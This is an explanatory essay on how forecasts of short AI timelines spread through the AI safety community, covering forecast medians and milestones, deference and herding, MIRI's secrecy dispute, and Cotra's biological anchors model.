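# How short AI timelines spread through the AI safety community

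## Forecasts of advanced AI and the ways a forecast spreads

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, such as doing most of the intellectual work that people now do. Researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI rely on them to decide what to study and how long a project can take. In 2020 many of these researchers used as a reference point the median estimate of about 2050 from Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*.

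By November 2026, several prominent forecasts put advanced AI in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive that year, unless people deliberately slowed the work substantially. They write for the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of around 2050 in early 2020, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Cotra's timelines have shortened too. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away.

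The change from 2050 to 2027 is a very large revision, but the two dates refer to different events. The 2050 date is a median forecast for AI that transforms the economy, while the 2027 date is for AI that takes over research inside an AI company. Judging how far opinion has moved requires knowing what each number summarises and which event it dates.

### What a timeline is

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the dates when an event might happen. A forecaster assigns some probability to next year, some to the year after, and so on, with the remainder for "much later or never". Most people report only the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

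In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked with the AI Futures Project, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This forecast is right-skewed, with the second quarter of the probability spread over seven years and the third over eleven. AI that speeds up its own development could bring the date forward, but no earlier than the present. A shortage of computing power or a basic flaw in current methods could delay it by decades.

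In a right-skewed distribution the most likely single year (the mode) comes before the median, sometimes well before. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 12% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 7% | 45% |
| 2032 | 6% | 51% |
| 2033–2040 | 24% (3% a year) | 75% |
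| 2041–2060 | 13% | 88% |
| After 2060, or never | 12% | 100% |

In this forecast, the most likely year is 2028 and the median falls in 2032. The forecaster can truthfully call 2028 the most likely year while giving an 80% chance that it will end without the event. The median also moves later as years pass without the event. If nothing happens in 2027, that year's 8% drops out and the remaining 92 points are scaled up to 100. Half of 92 is 46, and the running total from 2028 onwards reaches 46 at the end of 2033. The median is now about a year later, although the forecaster has learned only that the event did not happen in 2027.

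Newspapers have compared different kinds of forecast as if they were the same. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. That was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. When the group released a new forecasting model, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old most likely year with what the new model produced when every parameter was set to its median value. That result can differ from both the most likely year and the median in the model's simulations. The AI Futures Project objected, but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

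The meaning of "short" also depends on when the word was used. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30. Today "short timelines" usually means a substantial chance of very advanced AI within about five years.

### Which event the date belongs to

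Forecasters also predict different milestones. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, but definitions vary. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Other milestones are defined more precisely. Two of them come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in October 2023.

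| Milestone | What has to be true | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | AI Futures Project |
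| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI | AI Futures Project |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI can automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project |

In a survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, AI researchers' combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour more than sixty years after that. Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Yet machines that beat people at every task would presumably beat them at every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts notes that this pair of questions has always drawn very different answers. A writer's choice of which result to cite can therefore shift "what AI researchers expect" by more than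 sixty years.

One person's forecast can also vary with the milestone. Alexander's median for the gap between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years. His median for the gap between AGI and AI actually doing half of all knowledge work is ten. A headline could therefore give his forecast as 2034, 2038 or 2044 (roughly, since medians do not strictly add). The 2027 forecasts are also less confident about a harder milestone. Lifland and colleagues give AI that dominates top experts only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

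### The people among whom the forecasts circulate

The AI safety community consists of research non-profits, safety teams inside AI companies, a few funders, and the people who read and write on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

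McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's figure for 2022 was 400. These figures are rough, because McAleese listed organisations and made an intuitive guess for each after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noted that every revision of the technical series had been upwards and suggested that the current technical count was 50–100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The overall count also leaves out people who work on safety part-time or outside the listed organisations, and it includes bodies such as the European AI Office, whose staff may never read either forum. Somewhere between one thousand and a few thousand is about as precise an estimate as anyone can give.

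Influence over timelines is concentrated among far fewer people than that. McAleese's tables list 5 staff at the AI Futures Project and 31 at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Together the two organizations make up about 3% of the field, but their publications did much to start the shift to 2027.

The forecasts have spread less outside this group. A commenter on Toner's essay described someone asking a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. The physicists laughed, and one said "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that they might not know the latest AI, but added that people in tech might not know the latest physics.

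### Five routes by which a belief becomes common

The simplest explanation for a shared belief is that people saw the same evidence. In July 2022 Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050. Language models had done much better than he expected on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. He noted that the forecasting crowd had underestimated the results too. Everyone who had done so then had the same reason to revise their forecasts, and they could all have revised them without talking to one another.

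Readers often have to take some of the evidence on trust, however. Lifland and colleagues name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the biggest single source of their move to 2027. METR discloses in the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A reader who shortened their timeline after reading it was responding partly to the published evidence and partly to METR's opinion of the redacted evidence.

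Deference means moving towards a view because somebody else holds it. It is often sensible, since few people have time to study the question, but people can overcount the evidence when nobody keeps track of who is deferring to whom. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people in the community were treating one another's timelines as independent opinions when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. Suppose that hearing one well-informed person predict an early date should double the odds a listener gives to it. Hearing ten such people should multiply the odds by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, if each worked alone, but only by 2 if all ten got the view from one forecaster.

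Deference can lead a group to the wrong answer even when each member reasons correctly. A reply to Clarke's post cites a laboratory experiment by the economists Anderson and Holt. An urn holds either two light balls and one dark, or one light and two dark. Each player in turn draws a ball in private, puts it back, and announces a guess about which urn it is. If the first two players both say "mostly light", a third who draws a dark ball should still say "mostly light", because two light draws outweigh one dark. The same is true for every later player, so their announcements add no new information. When the urn is in fact mostly dark, the first two draws will both be light one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3), and all the players will then agree on the wrong answer. Convergence beyond what the shared evidence would produce is called herding.

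The players would do better to announce the colour of the ball they drew. In discussions of timelines, the equivalent of the ball is an independent impression, which MichaelA (2021) defines in *Independent impressions* as what a person would believe if they did not adjust for what other people believe. It can reflect other people's reasons, as far as the person knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold the view. An all-things-considered view also adjusts for what other people believe. Someone might read the evidence and arrive at 2040, learn that forecasters they respect say 2030, and settle on 2034. If they tell a friend only "2034", the friend may count the respected forecasters' view twice.

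The AI Futures Project uses "all-things-considered" a little more broadly, for any correction to a model's output. In April 2025, Lifland set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, although his models gave 2027 and 2028, mainly because he thought the models might be wrong.

The two kinds of belief can be hard to tell apart. Another reply to Clarke's post warns that someone who hears a technical reason why "AI is N years away" may think they are evaluating the reason when they are trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments.

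A belief can also become common in a group without anyone changing their mind, if people who already hold it are more likely to join. Suppose that, of 1,000 students, 100 expect AGI within ten years. If half of those 100 go into AI safety and only one in twenty of the other 900 does, the field gains 50 people who expect AGI within ten years and 45 who don't, so a view held by a tenth of the students is held by most of the recruits. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that something similar happened among researchers who work on AI and AGI, and that recorded predictions were probably decades too early as a result. The recruits may still be right, since people may join a field because they understood something sooner than others did, but the number of people in the field who expect AGI soon is weak evidence about when it will arrive.

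Some forecasts also get more attention than others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a case in which people mention their forecast only if it falls before 2050. Anyone collecting statements would then record only early dates and miss everybody who expected AI later. Surveys largely fix this because they also ask people who wouldn't volunteer a forecast, but they don't correct for selection into the field. Attention can also be uneven within a single document. *AI 2027* has one year in its title, but Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* told readers that several of the authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In November 2026, Mother Jones opened an article with quotations from some of the most alarmed people in AI safety. Further down, it reported that even this community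 mostly thinks such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Incentives can also influence forecasts. A charity that prepares for advanced AI can raise money more easily if the danger is five years away than if it is fifty, and an AI company seeking investment has reasons to say that the technology is close. Access and careers matter too. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the company, and Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the METR assessment received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no money from AI companies and says that it would now require recusal in such a case. Nothing in the public record suggests that the offer changed the findings, and it is not obvious which way it would have pushed them. Some incentives also favour later dates, because a forecaster who names an early year loses credibility if the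 prediction fails.

Several of these routes can influence one person's timeline in turn. In 2021 Lifland's median was about 2060, close to the published view of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Lifland discounted what people in AI safety said because he thought the field selected for short timelines. He moved his median to 2050 because of the 2022 benchmark results. By January 2024 it was 2038, and in the middle of that year he moved it to 2035, which he thinks was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He says he has forgotten exactly why he moved to either of the 2024 figures.

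## 2017 to 2019: private reasons for short timelines and the dispute over secrecy

Some AI safety researchers had shortened their timelines by 2017, several years before large language models became the main evidence. The most prominent worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its builders intend. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI was probably closer than they had believed. It listed some reasons for this change: AI was attracting more money and talent, leading companies had made AGI an explicit goal, research groups associated with AGI looked more profitable, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had overtaken the best human players without any large conceptual advance.

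The forecast was cautious by later standards. MIRI's researchers disagreed with one another, but their combined estimate gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. They thought arrival before 2035 was only moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. But MIRI said its list of reasons was far from exhaustive. In the same update, it announced that it would keep some new research private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid speeding up the arrival of AGI.

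Other claims came with even less detail. One participant in AI safety discussions in 2016 and 2017 later recalled people worrying that OpenAI staff had short timelines, without knowing which staff or how short their timelines were.

### The fire-alarm essay

In October 2017, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no public event would ever settle whether AGI was close. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

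Yudkowsky's explanation is that people stay put more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected no sign of AGI to have the same effect as an alarm, because when a computer does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when Deep Blue won at chess in 1997.

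He also argued that experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so how hard it seems to everyone else is poor evidence of when it will happen.

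Two cases do not show how often experts make this mistake, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when it was true. A reader's comment gives a reason to expect such misses even from good forecasters. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if AGI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, "about twenty years away" would be the right average forecast every year, including the year it arrived.

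Yudkowsky was especially critical of confident long timelines. At a conference where several famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive feat they were sure nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot could not unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60%. Within months one reached about 70%, still below the predicted limit.

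The same argument also weakens confident short timelines. Yudkowsky wrote that people can rarely predict such breakthroughs confidently more than a year or two ahead, and he did not claim to know that AGI was imminent. The essay still helped to spread the view that AGI might be near. One commenter wrote that it had raised their probability of short timelines "from very low to plausible". MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) featured the essay's conclusion, and a fundraising post by MIRI (2017) recommended the essay to readers who wanted to understand the organisation's new views.

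One commenter, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, objected that a lack of visible progress is still weak evidence that AGI is not close. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts disputed that people need an alarm at all. She pointed out that there was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons. Evidence and public statements can gradually make concern respectable.

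Events in 2023 gave her argument some support. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that, after ChatGPT and public statements by leading scientists, politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than it had expected. People could discuss the danger more freely, although they still disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, announced a much broader secrecy policy. The *2018 Update* (2018) says most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall.

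Soares mainly worried that theory meant to make AI safe might also make it more capable. He compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic bounds the rounding errors in a computer's calculations, which makes the results more trustworthy without making the computer faster, so publishing similar work on AI would be harmless. Probability theory cannot recognise a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of result MIRI would produce.

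He also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers reported holding back from ideas when they had not worked out whether publishing them might be dangerous. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. This is the researchers' own account, and MIRI did not describe any controlled comparison.

Soares argued that short timelines weakened the case for secrecy. If existing methods were already close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how anyone built it, so publishing them would be less dangerous than if AGI were far away. Because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, he did not want a publication policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

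Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would make recruitment harder, reduce feedback from outside researchers, and make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support. By December 2020 he had concluded that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as MIRI recalled in its 2024 update. Nobody can say whether outside criticism would have saved it or ended it sooner. The failure is also weak evidence about whether MIRI's timelines were right, since the research could have failed whether or not the forecasts were correct.

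### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published *The AI Timelines Scam* in July 2019. She described an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of the reasons for believing this had to be kept secret because they would help other people build AGI sooner. When she told a colleague about this, he called it a very good lie because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought this was the most likely explanation.

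Taylor began by arguing that the leader of an expensive project has to persuade funders it is worth the cost, and that an AI project looks more valuable if AI is close. Her example was Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won a very large European grant but did not produce the simulated brain on time.

Fear of a rival can also raise money. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation programme to build intelligent computers, and American researchers used it to argue for more AI funding at home. The programme fell far short of its aims.

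Outsiders can normally test an optimistic forecast by examining the reasons for it. When those reasons are secret, outsiders can't tell a forecaster who has made a real discovery from one who has fooled himself. Taylor added that a well-regarded person in AI safety had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments on timelines, because getting people to think about them might speed up AI. If others received similar advice, the critics best able to find a mistake would have been under pressure to stay quiet.

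Taylor labelled the post as her opinion, based on suggestive evidence, and did not offer a technical case that AGI was far away. She expected readers to ask why she had not assessed the technical arguments instead. She answered that social pressures affect which arguments people get to read, especially people without expertise in AI.

In the comments, Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" because he thought Taylor was using the language of deliberate fraud for people who might be sincere but biased. He added that a biased source can still be right, and that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, so companies' incentives to exaggerate did not explain their views. People who expected AGI soon had also complained to him that they were the ones who could not speak freely, for fear of being called alarmists.

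Alexander's last point is hard to dismiss, because Yudkowsky had described the same pressure two years earlier. Some people may have exaggerated short timelines to funders while others hid them from colleagues. Taylor's description also fits MIRI only in part, because MIRI had published several of its reasons for shorter timelines and its 2018 policy concerned research results. Secrecy would also have been an odd way to raise money, since Soares expected it to make fundraising harder. Taylor's point about checking is stronger, because it applies even if everyone involved is honest.

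### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The best argument for withholding reasons for short timelines is that they may reveal how to build AGI. Someone who expects AGI soon because of an unpublished training method cannot fully explain their forecast without revealing the method. But this argument applies to only some of the evidence. Rising investment and AlphaGo's victories were already public, so MIRI could cite them without helping anyone build AGI.

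Announcing a date can also encourage a race, even if it reveals nothing technical. A government that hears AGI is five years away may decide to fund its own programme, as American researchers hoped theirs would after the Japanese announcement. This is a reason to publicise forecasts carefully, but the reason is weaker once the best-funded companies are already racing.

Naming a year may also anchor readers, pulling their own estimates towards the first number they hear. A related effect may explain the gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations in AI Impacts' surveys. In the 2016 survey, which Yudkowsky cited, the forecasts were 44 years for tasks and 121 years for occupations. One commenter suspected that researchers asked about occupations gave later dates because they had first answered questions about individual jobs and wanted to be consistent. The survey did not isolate this effect,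 but if the commenter is right, answering a few earlier questions shifted experts' forecasts by decades.

One argument for openness is that it helps people catch errors. The panellist who named Winograd schemas made a prediction that others could check, but nobody can check a forecast whose date is vague and whose reasons are private. Open forecasts also help people coordinate. If their forecasts are private, a funder who expects AGI in 2035 and a research group planning for 2060 may not discover that they disagree until they have wasted several years. Soares acknowledged that holding results back could lead outside researchers to duplicate MIRI's work.

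Openness also lets people judge an argument without relying on the speaker's rank. A student who can read the reasons may find a flaw that a famous researcher missed. If the student hears only the conclusion, they have to decide how much to trust the researcher, and will probably give too much weight to reputation and seniority.

A forecaster can publish dates while keeping dangerous details private. In its 2024 update, MIRI reported an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers. Their median estimate for AGI was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years. Most expected it in under ten years, but one expected it in 52. Publishing the spread makes it harder for readers to fix on one number, although they still can't check the reasoning behind the estimates. MIRI also called candid public communication a good default in the update, a marked change of emphasis from 2018.

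Taylor has continued to press for forecasts that people can check. Her *2023 in AI predictions*, published at the start of 2024, collects dated predictions so that readers can return to them once the dates have passed.

### What a listener should infer from private reasons

Saying "I have private reasons" for short timelines is evidence for them if people are more likely to say it when AGI is near. If the speaker would say it anyway, because they want funding or because their friends all believe it, it is very weak evidence. A sincere speaker may also have misunderstood the secret evidence, and nobody outside can correct them.

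Repeated claims from one circle add even less evidence, since Clarke's warning about treating shared opinions as independent applies here too. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, then talks to ten friends who have all seen the same unpublished argument. The argument has a 60% chance of convincing the group if AGI is that close, and a 30% chance if it is not. Each member has a 90% chance of claiming private reasons if the group is convinced, and a 10% chance if it is not.

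The listener should move from 20% to about 30% after hearing one member say it, and only to about 33% after hearing it from all ten. The ten statements make it almost certain that the group is convinced, but the group is only twice as likely to be convinced if AGI is near as if it is not.

A listener can learn more by asking where a belief in short timelines came from than by counting the people who hold it. They can also reverse Yudkowsky's conference question by asking the speaker what AI will do within two years that most experts think it won't. The speaker can often answer without revealing a method, and if several of their surprising predictions have come true, the listener has good reason to take their next private claim more seriously. When the evidence has to stay secret, an independent reviewer can examine it, as METR did for its partly redacted report on Anthropic in 2026. The listener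 then has to trust the reviewer, who has less reason than the speaker to want a particular answer.

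## 2020 and 2021: GPT-3 and the biological anchors model

Outsiders could not check the reasons that MIRI kept private, but in 2020 OpenAI published two results that anyone could extrapolate. That September, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a model that used trends in computing to estimate when transformative AI would arrive.

### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

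A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported that loss falls in a regular way as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text, or the computation used in training. Some of these trends held over more than a ten-million-fold increase. Changes to the network's shape made little difference.

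The relationship is a power law. Loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. For the amount of text, the exponent is −0.095, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text cuts it by about 6%, provided nothing else is in short supply. These gains are small, but a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a forecaster can extend it. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

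GPT-3 showed what practical abilities a language model could gain as its loss fell. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the system, describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The largest had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, released the year before. It could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that it rose faster when the model was given a few examples than when it was given none. On some tasks, GPT-3 beat systems trained specifically for them.

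*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

If more computation reliably produces better AI, a forecaster can ask when developers will be able to afford a given amount of it. Unlike insight, computation has a unit, a price and decades of price history. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, the forum post *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* combined growth in computing, algorithms and budgets. It used a 2018 OpenAI estimate that the computation in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. Later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months, which means growth of about fourfold a year rather than twelvefold. Forecasters who trusted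 a short trend could therefore be misled even about a measurable quantity.

Neither OpenAI result showed how much computation transformative AI would need. Cotra looked for the answer in biology.

### Six guesses at the computation required

Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She measured the computation needed for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

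Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each one fires roughly once a second. She assumed that AI would be somewhat less efficient and need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Judging by the neural networks of the time, a model running at that rate would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

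In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she estimated the cost of training such a network with this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model does in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. H is the "effective horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That might be only a few seconds or minutes for answering customer-service calls, but it could be years for a task like running a company.

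The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, since she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She divided that range into three and treated each part as a separate hypothesis. She based three more hypotheses on a human lifetime, the human genome and the whole of animal evolution. The weights below are Cotra's, and the medians come from *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

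| Hypothesis | What training would have to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for AI's lower efficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-scale network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network that runs at brain scale but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
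| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale network with feedback over weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

Cotra calculated the lifetime and evolution figures mostly by multiplication. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. For evolution, she assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

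She then lowered the probability of very small compute requirements. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and roughly $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if that much compute, or slightly more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have paid for it. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷.

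The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the weights matter a great deal. The weights are judgements based on what Cotra called "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

### Working out a date

Cotra then forecast when somebody could afford these amounts. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result roughly every two to three years. She also expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

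Take the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the most weight:

1. The requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so training would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual output.
2. By 2025 prices have halved twice. If algorithms also improve every 2.5 years, they have halved the requirement twice as well. The cost is now one-sixteenth of what it was, or about $1.9 × 10¹⁶.
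3. The largest budget in 2025 is $10⁹, so the cost is about 19 million times too high. Closing that gap takes a little over 24 doublings.
4. Each year contributes 0.4 of a doubling from prices, 0.4 from algorithms and 0.5 from spending, or 1.3 in total. The gap closes in just under 19 years, late in 2043.
5. The limit on spending starts to bind around 2042, if US GDP grows by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020. That delays the date to 2044.

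This sketch uses a single value for each input and leaves out Cotra's limits on how far algorithms could improve. Her model did a similar calculation across a wide range of requirements for each hypothesis and combined the results using the weights. The resulting probability that the necessary computation would be affordable was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

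She also published aggressive inputs, which gave a median of 2040, and conservative ones, which gave a median of 2090, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%. People who quoted "2050" usually left this range out.

### Why people adopted 2050

Cotra released the report as a draft and asked readers not to spread its graphs widely, because the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's official view. But the report was hard to ignore because her employer probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, as Scott Alexander pointed out in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. The forecast could influence where millions of dollars went. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, that the method was the best available for making a best-guess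 estimate. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of safety research, devoted a whole issue to the report.

Unlike the private forecasts of 2017 to 2019, the report was also open to correction. Cotra supplied a spreadsheet and a Python program in which readers could change the inputs. In a question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2021), she described how someone who knew more about hardware could replace her figure with a better one. People who disagreed about dates could then debate how fast chips get cheaper, a question that evidence can settle.

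Readers put their own numbers into Cotra's model. Alexander changed the weights, assumed slower falls in hardware prices and faster algorithmic progress, and cut the spending limit to a tenth of Cotra's, but the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) used predictions from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, and their inputs moved the median further, to about 2090. By the time Hadshar published, the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024.

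Most people who relied on the report probably never opened the spreadsheet. The report was more than 200 pages long with its appendices, and Epoch AI thought that few people had read it in full, although it had probably influenced many safety researchers. Someone who repeated "about 2050" was often deferring to Cotra, or to Karnofsky's opinion of Cotra, and so was also accepting her weights.

### A trillion times more computation

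Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became director of the AI Futures Project, thought the model gave too little probability to the near future. He had experimented with the spreadsheet and found that he disagreed with Cotra most about how much computation training would require. Kokotajlo (2021) turned this disagreement into a thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude). In 2016, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster, and over the next five years DeepMind and OpenAI use 10³⁵ FLOP on projects that in reality used about 10²³. Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that one of them would produce transformative AI.

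Kokotajlo attached a poll for readers to answer that question, and their answers have implications for timelines. A reader who answers 80%, for example, thinks the requirement probably lies between 10²³ and 10³⁵ FLOP. At the growth rates used above, the largest developer in 2030 could afford the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, halfway along that range in orders of magnitude. If the reader spreads the 80% evenly across those orders of magnitude, the chance that the requirement is within reach by 2030 is about 40%, compared with 8% in Cotra's model.

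Cotra put less weight on the low end because companies had not found transformative AI at prices they could already pay. Confining the same 80% to the range from 10²⁷ to 10³⁵ reduces the chance by 2030 to about 22%, which is still nearly three times her figure. The rest of the difference comes from her biological comparisons, most of which put the requirement above 10³¹.

However, the reader doesn't have to spread the probability evenly. Kokotajlo's examples were projects designed to use 10³⁵ FLOP, so they could persuade someone that 10³⁵ is enough without showing that 10²⁹ might be enough. One answer is that a person who rules out the largest requirements has to move that probability somewhere, and should raise the probability of every smaller requirement in proportion. This helps only if they already gave the smaller requirements a reasonable chance.

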